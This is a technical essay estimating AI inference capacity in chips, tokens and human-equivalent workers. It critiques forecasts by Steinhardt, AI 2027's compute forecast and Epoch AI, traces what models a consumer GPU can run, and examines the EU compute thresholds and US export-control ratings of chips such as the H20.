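Compute was already scarce. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* reported in spring 2026 that renting a Blackwell chip cost $4.08 an hour, up 48% in two months. Token traffic through OpenAI's API had risen from 6 billion to 15 billion a minute between October and late March. According to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*, weekly traffic on OpenRouter quadrupled between January and March, and Anthropic began limiting access at busy times.

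A shortage can coexist with a large calculated surplus for several reasons. The estimate assumes that every rack runs inference, but companies also use chips for training and other work. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. The models in demand may also be larger than Kimi K2.6, and real racks may be several times slower than the calibrated figure, as the InferenceX test suggests. The token counts also mix search summaries, which take little compute, with long coding sessions.

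Epoch AI also estimated demand from the heaviest users, software engineers. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens. That would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6, assuming each request has 25,000 input tokens per 1,000 of output and 80% of the input is billed at the lower price for cached text. Meta's staff used an average of about 1 million output tokens a day. There are about 30 million software engineers in the world, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If that share of all engineers each used 1 million to 25 million output tokens a day, they would together need 200 million to 4 billion per second.

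The racks could meet the upper demand figure with 25,000-token prompts, for which the supply is 6 billion tokens per second, but not with 128,000-token prompts, for which it is 500 million. The comparison for 128,000-token prompts overstates the shortfall, because longer prompts also use up the $300 faster. Kimi K2.6 costs $4 per million output tokens, so the 25 million output tokens cost $100. The other $200 pays for input, at about $0.32 per million tokens. At 128 input tokens for each output token, a million output tokens cost about $45 including input, and the budget covers 6.7 million. The upper demand figure then falls from 4 billion to about 1.1 billion tokens per second, roughly twice the estimated supply.

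## From tokens to numbers of AI workers

A supply of 20 billion tokens per second is hard to picture, so forecasters often convert tokens into people. Chips times tokens per chip gives the aggregate throughput. Dividing that by the per-user speed gives the number of copies of a model that can run side by side, and comparing the per-user speed with a person's gives the pace of each copy. Together they give

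human equivalents = copies × (speed of a copy / speed of a person) = aggregate throughput / speed of a person

The number of AI workers, measured in human equivalents, is the aggregate throughput, which depends on hardware, divided by an assumed speed for a person in tokens per second. The speed of each copy cancels out, so 1,000 copies at human speed count the same as 10 copies at 100 times human speed.

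*Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that the resources used to train a model could run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. It also quotes a claim that about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 could run in parallel, each producing 10 words per second.

### How many tokens a chip produces

The quickest way to estimate tokens per second per chip is to divide the chip's arithmetic rate by the number of operations in a forward pass. GPT-4 uses about 280 billion weights per token, according to the unofficial 2023 report on its architecture, so a pass takes about 560 billion operations. An A100 does 312 trillion operations per second, which would allow about 560 tokens per second.

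The arithmetic limit greatly overestimates throughput. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 560 GB, which the chip can read fewer than four times per second. That rate is the maximum throughput for a batch of one, though some calculations treat it as a lower limit on throughput in general. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that 128 A100s could produce a million GPT-4 tokens for $4.90 of compute. At $1 per chip per hour, that works out to 57 tokens per second per chip, a tenth of the arithmetic limit and 16 times the memory limit for a batch of one.

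The tenfold gap between the arithmetic limit and SemiAnalysis's estimate changes the estimated number of AI workers by the same factor. Running 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at 10 words per second would take about 7,000 A100s at the arithmetic limit, but 70,000 by SemiAnalysis's estimate.

Reading prompts comes much closer to the arithmetic limit than generating output does. One engineer who ran Llama 3 70B on eight H100s with vLLM reported about 100,000 prompt tokens per second, 88% of the limit, but only about 3,200 output tokens per second with long prompts.

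### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

In 2023, Jacob Steinhardt used his 2022 calculation of the shortest forward pass in a forecast of language models in 2030. He assumed that humans think at 380 words per minute, or about 500 tokens per minute. In early April 2023, GPT-4 wrote 370 words per minute and GPT-3.5-turbo wrote 1,200. His median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed, or 42 tokens per second, and his middle 50% range was half to 20 times human speed.

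Speeds in SemiAnalysis's 2026 benchmarks already exceed that median. A Kimi K2 model ran at 64 tokens per second per user and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 100, which are 8 and 12 times Steinhardt's human speed. Both models are open, and the leading closed ones may be larger and slower.

To estimate the number of copies, Steinhardt assumed that a company could run a finished model on the chips that trained it. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train and uses 350 billion FLOP per pass, so the same compute could run about 900 billion passes, or 3,400 years of human thinking without sleep. He expected training compute to grow 33,000-fold by 2030 and the compute per pass to grow only as the square root of that, which would raise the 3,400 years about 180-fold. He then corrected for GPT-3 being four times too large for its training compute and for a shortage of training text, and estimated 1.8 million years,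 with a range of 400,000 to 10 million.

This calculation divides FLOP by FLOP per forward pass, a shortcut that fails for GPT-4. Chips reach about a third of their peak rate in training. If they reach only a tenth of it in inference, the same chips can produce less than a third of the tokens that Steinhardt's method estimates.

### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how many AI researchers the leading company could run. It measures hardware in H100 equivalents, which express a chip's arithmetic rate as a multiple of an H100's. It forecasts that the company would have 7 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2027 and 15 million at the end, and would use 6% of them to run the researchers.

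The last two rows of the table are calculated from the others, assuming 10 tokens per second for a person (roughly Dean's figure) and two operations per weight.

| 2027 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Speed of each (tokens/s) | 230 | 290 | 360 | 430 |
| Weights (trillions, dense equivalent) | 10 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Assumed speed-up of AI research | 4× | 10× | 50× | 2,000× |
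| Human equivalents (millions) | 7 | 12 | 18 | 26 |
| Share of peak 4-bit arithmetic needed | 87% | 98% | 57% | 26% |

Dean's summary rounds the last quarter up to a million copies at 50 times human speed.

He calculated the speeds from memory bandwidth. His hypothetical in-house chip has the arithmetic rate of 100 H100s, 720 TB/s of bandwidth and 17.8 TB of memory. One chip could hold a 10-trillion-weight model at 4 bits and the caches of 440 sequences of 20,000 tokens. Each pass would read 16 TB, so every sequence would get 45 tokens per second. Ten chips could instead share one copy of the weights and serve ten sequences at 1,350 tokens per second each. The first-quarter figure lies between these speeds. If 4,000 chips work in groups of four, with 300 sequences per group, each pass reads 12.5 TB in 4.3 milliseconds, so every sequence gets 230 tokens per second.

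That leaves no allowance for losses. In Epoch AI's calibration on Blackwell chips, servers reached 30% of peak memory bandwidth and 65% of peak arithmetic throughput. The bandwidth loss alone would cut 230 tokens per second to about 70. Dean does not account for arithmetic limits, but in the first half of the year his copies would need 87% to 98% of the chips' peak arithmetic throughput, even at 4 bits. If "dense equivalent" means that each token uses 10 trillion weights, his figures for those two quarters are ceilings that no real server would reach.

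Dean's forecasts of chip counts have been more accurate. He expected the world to have 18 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and The Decoder reported more than 15 million in January 2026. He expected 40 million by the end of 2026. A year's growth from 15 million would give 39 million at the 2.6-fold annual rate that Li found for 8-bit arithmetic, or 50 million at the longer-term rate of 3.3-fold reported by Emberson. Dean assumed that the leading company would have an average of 1 million during 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI had 386,000 at the start of that year and 1.7 million at the end, an average of about 0.9 million if the number grew at a constant percentage rate.

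### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, first estimates how many tokens GPT-5 produced per day, using two methods. One starts from OpenAI's roughly 480,000 H100 equivalents for inference, which could do about 10²⁵ FLOP per day at 5% to 30% utilisation. A GPT-5 token probably took 100 to 600 billion FLOP, so this gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens. The other starts from the roughly 4 billion messages ChatGPT sent per day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for other companies' use through the API, that comes to 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

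Epoch AI also converted tokens into workers in two ways. The first assumes that a person thinks at 380 words per minute for eight hours, or about 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI's output equals that of 80 million people. The second uses tasks from METR, a research organisation that times human programmers on software problems and gives the same problems to AI systems. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that took a person an hour, so an eight-hour workday corresponds to 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's output equals that of 2.4 to 24 million workers. The combined estimate had a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million.

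Some earlier estimates of the number of AI workers divided the hardware's computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain's computing power is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a very uncertain figure, the same hardware would equal about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI calls this 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only about 60 to 70 times as large. The brain calculation assumes that each worker thinks 24 hours a day, and with an eight-hour day it gives about 350,000 workers.

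The figure of 7 million is not a hardware bound, because 480,000 H100s running at their full 8-bit arithmetic rate could produce 140 to 820 trillion GPT-5 tokens per day, 7 to 43 times the 19 trillion. Epoch AI also checked against Google, whose models handled about 35 trillion tokens per day, but this check is weak if Google's count includes input tokens.

Epoch AI's assumption of 1.1 million H100 equivalents looks right, since steady growth between OpenAI's totals for 2024 and 2025 gives about 1.2 million at the start of October 2025. Steinhardt's method was far off. He expected the training hardware of 2030 to run about 1.5 million copies at human speed, but by his measure of 500 tokens per minute, 19 trillion tokens per day is already equivalent to 26 million people thinking around the clock. Models stayed much smaller than he assumed. His scaling rule implies about 8 trillion weights,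 while Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion per token.

A newer estimate starts from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips companies can make. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) converted projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 into a number of GB300 chips, and then into a number of agents. According to Epoch AI's list of publications, *Economic impact of AI*, the result is 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable models, or billions on efficient open ones. Li and Bye write that this many agents could easily work more hours than all knowledge workers in the United States. Delays in building data centres could postpone this.

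### Converting the world's output

Epoch AI estimated that all the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion, 6 billion or 500 million tokens per second, depending on prompt length. If a person thinks one word every 250 milliseconds, or about 5 tokens per second, then 20 billion tokens per second is equivalent to 4 billion people thinking, and 500 million is equivalent to 100 million people.

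The table adds Epoch AI's two measures of a workday. It assumes that the chips run day and night.

| One person equals | Prompts of 8,000 tokens | 25,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens/s without a break | 4 billion | 1.2 billion | 100 million |
| 240,000 tokens per workday (thinking speed) | 7 billion | 2.1 billion | 180 million |
| 0.8 million tokens per workday (METR tasks, low) | 2.2 billion | 650 million | 54 million |
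| 8 million tokens per workday (METR tasks, high) | 220 million | 65 million | 5.4 million |

Context length changes the estimate in each row 40-fold, and the choice of row changes it about 30-fold. Estimates for the same racks therefore range from the equivalent of 5 million people to 7 billion.

Some combinations are more plausible than others. An agent that writes several hundred thousand tokens on a task has a long context for much of the time, so the METR rows belong with the right-hand columns. But Epoch AI's total for 128,000-token prompts is too low for agents that reuse their KV cache. The METR rows are also based on GPT-5, while the token totals are for Kimi K2.6, which might need more tokens for the same task or fail at it.

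### What a token is worth

Reading and thinking speeds are a convenient yardstick because they are similar. Steinhardt cites about 300 words per minute for reading, 160 for speaking, about 400 for listening and 380 for thinking. The thinking figure is for elliptic thought, in which people think in fragments. Written out as full sentences, the same thoughts come to about 4,200 words per minute, or 93 tokens per second. On that measure, a model that writes 64 tokens per second is slower than a person, and all the figures based on thinking speed shrink by a factor of 11.

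Language models also use words differently from people. Steinhardt notes that they are wordy, so each word accomplishes less than a person's, but that some of their output, such as code, would take a person much longer to produce than the same number of words of thought. Counting tokens per task avoids this problem because it compares finished work, but the count depends heavily on the task. Epoch AI points out that translation takes GPT-5 far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest, and for this reason it uses a compromise between the two measures for its median of 7 million workers.

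Before answering, reasoning models generate many tokens that users do not see. These hidden tokens use as much chip time as visible ones, so leaving them out overestimates the number of workers. Dean checked his estimate for 2024 by calculating that OpenAI's employees each used about 800,000 tokens per day, which he converted into 16 minutes of generation at 100 tokens per second. The 16 minutes covers only the visible text, since he assumed eight hidden tokens for every visible one. Generating all 800,000 tokens at that speed takes 2.2 hours.

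Agents also inflate token counts by rereading the same text. In August 2026, agents on OpenRouter used 7.3 trillion tokens and people used 1.4 trillion, but more than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Dividing the total token count by a human thinking speed therefore counts the same text as new work each time an agent rereads it.

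The conversion from tokens to work also changes quickly. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. If that carried over to ordinary work, a fixed budget would buy 13 times as many AI workers of a given skill each year, while the world's stock of chips grows about threefold a year.

### Copies against speed

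Running more copies of a model does not speed up a research project whose steps depend on each other, so a forecast also has to include how fast each copy runs. Steinhardt relied on his k² rule that a cluster can run a model k² times as fast if its total output falls to 1/k. He wrote that the hardware for 1.8 million copies at 5 times human speed could instead run a fifth as many at 125 times human speed, which would do 360,000 years of work in three days. But under his rule, with k = 5, each copy runs 25 times as fast and total output falls fivefold, so the number of copies falls 125-fold, to 14,400. They would do about 14,400 years of work in three days.

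The measured trade-off is still worse. In SemiAnalysis's tests, raising per-user speed about tenfold cut the number of users per GPU from 236 to fewer than one. That is a drop of about 300-fold, compared with the 34-fold or so that the k² rule predicts. Dean acknowledges that he did not fully account for delays between chips. If each synchronisation takes 1.5 microseconds, as the NVIDIA limit study assumes, his 250-layer model would spend 1.1 milliseconds per token waiting. His top speed would fall from 1,350 tokens per second to about 540, and his speed of 230 tokens per second would fall to about 180.

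Models look less fast when compared with people on tasks than on thinking speed. If GPT-5 needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour of human work, it has to write 28 to 280 tokens per second to keep up with the person. A copy running at 230 tokens per second, which is 23 times human speed by Dean's estimate, would finish the task in 7 to 72 minutes. An agent can shorten this by splitting the work among several copies, but only where the parts don't depend on each other.

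### Whether more researchers mean more research

The estimates add copies together as if each one contributed equally. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this fails for research. Doubling a factory's inputs can double its output, but if two teams discover the same algorithm, the second discovery adds nothing new. Although economic models of automated research allow for diminishing returns, they assume that enough researchers can produce any rate of progress. Trammell finds this implausible because no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to design, install and test each improvement before starting on the next.

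He sees two bottlenecks in AI research. Some experimental steps must wait for earlier ones, and researchers must avoid duplicating each other's work and combine their results. At any time, the available tools limit how many researchers can usefully work. The effect of automation depends on how fast that limit rises. If it rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, progress explodes as the usual models predict. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, progress still explodes, but later. If it rises just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate.

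New copies of an AI researcher start with the same weights and context and can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But copies of one model also share its biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. To find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat work, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to improve the training of a small language model.

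Computing power for experiments is another constraint, though AI 2027's defenders answer that better researchers use it more efficiently. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* attributes about half of AI scaling since 2020 to better algorithms, so making algorithmic progress ten times as fast with the same chips would make AI improve five times as fast overall. Sceptics reply that researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

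In Dean's compute budget for the end of 2027, his company uses 35% of its computing power for experiments and only 6% for running researchers, because he expects research labour to be plentiful and experiment capacity scarce. In his table, the number of human equivalents grows less than fourfold during 2027, while the assumed speed-up of research grows 500-fold. Nearly all the acceleration therefore comes from how good each copy is, which token counts don't measure. In November 2026, none of six leading models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees on real work tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

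## What level of capability a fixed machine can run

Training determines the quality of each copy of a model, while hardware limits which models can run and how fast. For a fixed machine, such as one consumer graphics card, the best score among the models that fit in its memory shows what people have achieved with that machine so far.

### Epoch AI's 2025 measurement

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that it takes 6 to 12 months for an open model that fits on one gaming card to match the best scores of any model. The cards were NVIDIA's RTX 4090, with 24 GB of memory, and its successor, the RTX 5090, with 32 GB.

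Epoch AI first calculated the largest model that fits in each GPU's memory. It assumed 4-bit weights at 0.54 bytes each, about 6.6 GiB for the KV cache of an 8,000-token text, and 2 GiB for other software. That leaves room for about 27 billion weights on the RTX 4090 and 40 billion on the RTX 5090. For each benchmark, it then drew one trend line through the top scores of models within the limit and another through the top scores of all models. The lag is the average time between the lines.

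| Measure | What it tests | Average lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions, multiple choice | 7.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many academic subjects | 7.3 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Average over several benchmarks | 6.3 |
| LM Arena | Users' preferences between two answers | 12.4 |

For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer.

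The memory calculation is too strict to be an upper bound. Epoch AI converts 24 GB to 22.4 GiB, but makers of graphics cards already count in binary units. The 16 GB card that Qiu and colleagues tested reported 16,302 MiB, or 15.9 GiB. Epoch AI's cache estimate is about 870 KB per token, five times what Llama 3 70B stores at the same precision. But 4-bit files often take up more than the assumed 0.54 bytes per weight, and some recent ones are closer to 0.63. Correcting all three, with Llama 3 70B's cache size, raises the limits to about 35 billion weights for the RTX 4090 and 49 billion for the RTX 5090. Higher limits let in more models, so they could shorten the measured lag but not lengthen it.

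### Newer evidence

As of October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists no update to the consumer-card measurement. Epoch's newer figures cover open models of any size, most of which are far too large for a gaming card. Since January 2026, these open models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, and by six to seven months in cyber security.

Other sources allow a rough update for models that fit on one card. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. OpenAI had released GPT-5 eight months earlier. The best closed models scored 57 at the time.

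By August, Qwen3.8 27B had scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (Willison 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). The top score at the time was 61, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (*Claude Debuts Another Opus*). In a June snapshot, the first closed model to reach 51 was GPT-5.4, which dates from March at the latest (yaroslavvb 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). Qwen3.8 27B therefore came about five months after the first closed model with a similar score. The lag could be somewhat longer, because one model in both lists scored two points higher in August than in June, which suggests the scale had shifted.

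Small models do much worse on facts. On a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42, Qwen3.5 with 397 billion weights scored −30, and GPT-5 scored −10. Artificial Analysis concludes that longer reasoning can't close this gap, because recall improves with the number of weights.

### One card and one model

Qwen3.8 27B is a dense model, and its 4-bit weights take up about 17 GB. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* puts the card's bandwidth at 1.8 TB/s, so ordinary decoding of a short text can't exceed

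1,800 GB/s / 17 GB = 106 tokens per second

or about 380,000 tokens per hour. With vLLM, the card reached only 20 tokens per second. SGLang, a competing program, was almost three times as fast, at just over half the ceiling. A third program, llama.cpp, took about 30 minutes to produce the first token of an answer to a very long prompt, which Tom's Hardware suspects is a bug.

Speculative decoding can exceed the limit for ordinary decoding here too. Meta's Muse Glimmer has about 30 billion weights and comes in compressed versions of 17 to 20 GB, so its limit for ordinary decoding on an RTX 5090 is roughly 90 to 106 tokens per second. Digital Trends' *Meta’s new AI model runs entirely offline* reports that it ran on that card at 233 tokens per second with a drafter and 75 without one.

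Memory also limits how much text the model can process at once. It accepts up to 262,000 tokens, but on one RTX 5090 vLLM's standard settings allowed only 32,000 and SGLang 37,740. On 24 GB cards, llama.cpp handled about 112,000 tokens by storing the cache in 8 bits. Benchmark organisations usually test models on data-centre hardware, so published scores reflect the full context and may be too high for the same model on a gaming card. Compression itself seems to have a smaller effect. Meta reports an accuracy loss of 0.2% for the larger compressed version of Muse Glimmer and 1% for the smaller.

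### A lower bound that keeps rising

The RTX 4090 went on sale in 2022, and its memory and bandwidth have not changed since. The table lists some of the best GPQA Diamond scores among models in Epoch AI's data that fit on the card, beside the best score of any model in the data at the time. Random guessing would give 25%.

| Date | Model that fits on the card | Weights (billions) | Score | Best score of any model |
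|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Mistral 7B | 7 | 18% | 35% |
| April 2024 | Phi-3 Medium | 14 | 33% | 47% |
| June 2024 | Gemma 2 27B | 27 | 36% | 54% |
| December 2024 | Phi-4 | 15 | 58% | 75% |
| April 2025 | Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 15 | 69% | 84% |

By April 2026, Qwen3.5 27B had reached 86%, 68 points above the October 2023 score. The October 2023 score was therefore not the limit of the card's capability, although the speed limits calculated for the card then still hold.

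The best score so far is a lower bound on what the card can do. The true maximum is the highest score among all models that could fit in its memory, including those nobody has trained. Each new record raises the lower bound, but neither these records nor the card's bandwidth sets an upper bound. For example, the largest version of Google's Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 27B both have 27 billion weights, so at the same precision they have almost the same maximum speed on any given chip. Gemma 3 scored 10 on the Intelligence Index in early 2025, and Qwen3.5 27B scored 37 a year later, even with its reasoning switched off.

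Which models fit also depends on what counts as the machine and on how far developers compress the weights. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that a card can run larger models with stronger compression or by keeping some weights in the computer's main memory, but expected a large loss of quality or speed. Two tests from late 2026 suggest that the loss of speed, at least, is shrinking. Bartlett (2026), in *A 74B model at 128K, on one used 3090*, ran a model with 74 billion weights on NVIDIA's 24 GB card from 2020 at about 90 tokens per second, with room for 128,000 tokens of text. If all the weights were on the card, they took up at most 2.5 bits each. The speed doesn't show whether a 74-billion-weight model at that precision gives better answers than a 27-billion-weight one at 4 bits.

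The second test, Axel Labs' *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090* (2026), is a company's account of its own product. It reports 79 tokens per second for a model whose weights take up 510 GB. Most of the weights sat in 468 GiB of main memory attached to a server processor. Reading all of them for every token would take 40 TB/s, about 40 times what the card's memory delivers, so each token must use only a small share. The result shows that an RTX 4090 can help run a 748-billion-weight model, but few people would call that computer a consumer machine.

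### How fast models of a given size improve

Estimates of this progress differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI combined its model capability index with data on training compute and estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, at MIT's FutureTech group, studied inference instead. They used the prices companies charge to run open models. Anyone can offer these models, so competition should keep the lowest price close to the cost. They used only current prices, so every model ran on today's hardware and the results exclude hardware progress. Within bands of similar MMLU-Pro scores, the lowest price fell 7-fold to 28-fold per year of release date, about 12-fold on average. A regression over all the open models, not only the cheapest, gave 3-fold to 4-fold. They summarize the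 rate as 3-fold to 10-fold a year. In reply to a reader, they agreed that many providers set prices for fast service, which weakens the link between price and cost.

*The Price of Progress* (2025), a later study involving the MIT group, found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. That rate partly reflects cheaper hardware and stronger competition, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier rate.

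None of these rates measures how quickly the models that a fixed card can run improve. Price depends mostly on a model's active weights, but the card's memory has to hold all the weights. Qwen3.5 27B, a dense model, scored the same as a mixture-of-experts model from the same family that has only 10 billion active weights but 122 billion in total, too many for the card.

Suppose nevertheless that the size needed for a given score shrank at these rates. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.7 trillion weights, 63 times as many as Qwen3.8 27B. Matching it with 27 billion weights would take 3.8 years at 3-fold a year, 1.8 years at 10-fold and 1.2 years at 28-fold. In fact, versions of both models scored within one point of each other in the same month. Small models may have improved faster than the price data suggest, but the index probably also underweights the benefits of extra size, such as factual knowledge.

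Part of the improvement in what a gaming card can run comes from training on large clusters. Developers have raised the amount of training data per active weight 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and Meta used its larger Muse Spark to teach Muse Glimmer.

### Score against tokens and time

A limit on speed restricts how much reasoning a given model can do before a deadline. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* lists scores and times for four reasoning settings on a newer and much harder version of the Intelligence Index, on which the model scores 20, compared with 52 on the earlier version. Multiplying the time per task by the speed gives the approximate number of tokens. The last three columns convert these token counts into minutes on an RTX 5090 for one sequence, ignoring the time to read prompts.

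| Reasoning setting | Score | Tokens per task | At the 106-token ceiling (min) | At 60 tokens/s (min) | At 20 tokens/s (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 10 | 45,000 | 7 | 12 | 37 |
| Low | 16 | 80,000 | 13 | 22 | 67 |
| Medium | 18 | 88,000 | 14 | 24 | 73 |
| Extra high | 20 | 111,000 | 17 | 31 | 92 |

With a limit of 30 minutes per task, the card could run the model at every reasoning setting if it reached its theoretical maximum speed, and at all but the highest setting at 60 tokens per second. At 20 tokens per second, it couldn't finish an average task even with reasoning off. Better software would raise the achievable score with the same card and model. These times are optimistic for a single card because the model read about 77 input tokens for each one it wrote, and many of the tasks may need more context than the card can hold.

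More tokens bring diminishing gains. In the April 2026 tests, switching on reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B from 37 to 42 points with four times as many tokens, and Google's Gemma 4 31B from 32 to 39 with 5.5 times as many. Each doubling of tokens therefore added two and a half to three points, so under a fixed deadline a model running on a card half as fast would score about that much lower. The gains also depended on the model. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 used 39 million tokens on the whole index, while Qwen3.5 used 98 million and scored three points higher.

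Some benchmarks now set the budget explicitly. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, a mathematics benchmark, allows $300 or 72 hours per problem. At 60 tokens per second, one sequence on an RTX 5090 would produce 15.6 million tokens in 72 hours. At the $3 per million output tokens that Artificial Analysis lists for Qwen3.8 27B, $300 would buy 100 million, not counting input. A card at that speed would therefore reach the time limit long before it had produced $300 worth of tokens, unless it ran several attempts at once. Scores under such limits depend on the budget as well as the model.

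### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Before companies sold reasoning time, researchers used training compute as a simpler guide to capability. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as developers increase its size, training data and training compute. Training compute is also easy for regulators to use, because developers have to plan it in advance and can estimate it before anyone tests the model.

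The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Developers of such models have extra duties, such as safety testing and incident reporting. They can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold for the same duties.

Models for consumer graphics cards usually fall below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, three times as much as reading a token, so a dense model with 27 billion weights would have to train on about 62 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, about four times what Meta used for Llama 3. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 6-fold a year, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 takes about 3 × 10²³ two years later, so a fixed threshold covers a given level of capability for only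 a few years.

Toby Ord raised a different objection in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). If companies improve results by letting a finished model reason for longer, its capability depends on compute used after training, which a training threshold doesn't count. Ord distinguishes this from inference used during training, where a developer runs a model at length to produce examples for training the next one, and the results become part of the new weights. Qwen3.8 27B supports his first point on a small scale, since the same weights score from 10 to 20 depending on the reasoning setting.

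Defenders of thresholds have a good reply to part of this. Heim and Koessler (2024) had already argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute should serve as a first filter to select models for closer testing, not as a measure of their risk. A filter can tolerate some error if regulators test the models it selects. The EU's rule also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, so it covers some of the inference inside a training programme.

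The tests of small models also suggest that extra reasoning can't fully replace training and size, because it didn't close their gap in factual knowledge. But the same reply is weaker for models below the threshold, because a filter never selects them and so nobody has to find out what they can do with a large inference budget.

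## Rating chips by arithmetic alone: the H20 and US export rules

The EU's compute threshold applies to models, while the United States also limits which chips companies may sell to China. Since 2023 it has rated chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which counts arithmetic and leaves out memory. NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market under these rules. Its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's, but it reads memory faster, so it can also generate text faster for a single user.

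### How to calculate TPP

The definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule issued by the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (a multiplication followed by an addition), in trillions per second. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, as datasheets do, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the advertised rate. The bit length is the length of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip supports several number formats, its rating is the highest result among them.

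The rule requires the rate for dense matrices, which is half the 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second on NVIDIA's H100 datasheet. The H100's TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits the chip is half as fast but the bit length doubles, so the TPP is the same.

The trade press published NVIDIA's figures for the H20. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 96 GB of memory with 4.0 TB/s of bandwidth, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) lists the same numbers. The H20's TPP is therefore 296 × 8 = 2,368. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025) rounds this to 2,400 and gives 15,800 for the H200. The H200 has the same arithmetic rate as the H100, but NVIDIA lists it with 141 GB of memory and 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth.

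### Where the H20 is faster

The table gives the single-chip bound for Llama 3 70B at 8 bits, with short texts and ordinary decoding. The last row is for one chip from the GB200 racks in Epoch AI's estimate.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Ceiling for one sequence (tokens/s) | Arithmetic ceiling (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 58 | 2,100 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 48 | 14,200 |
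| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 69 | 14,200 |
| GB200 (one chip) | 40,000 | 8.0 | 115 | 36,000 |

Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can decode a single sequence, while peak arithmetic throughput limits training, prefill and large batches of short conversations. Total processing performance (TPP) is proportional to peak arithmetic throughput, so it is a poor guide to which chip decodes faster for a few users.

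The H20's critical batch size is 37 sequences, compared with 295 for the H100. With short texts, the H20 has a higher ceiling on total throughput for batches of up to 44 sequences, above which the H100's ceiling is higher. Speculative decoding with four draft tokens per sequence makes the H20 compute bound at about 7 users.

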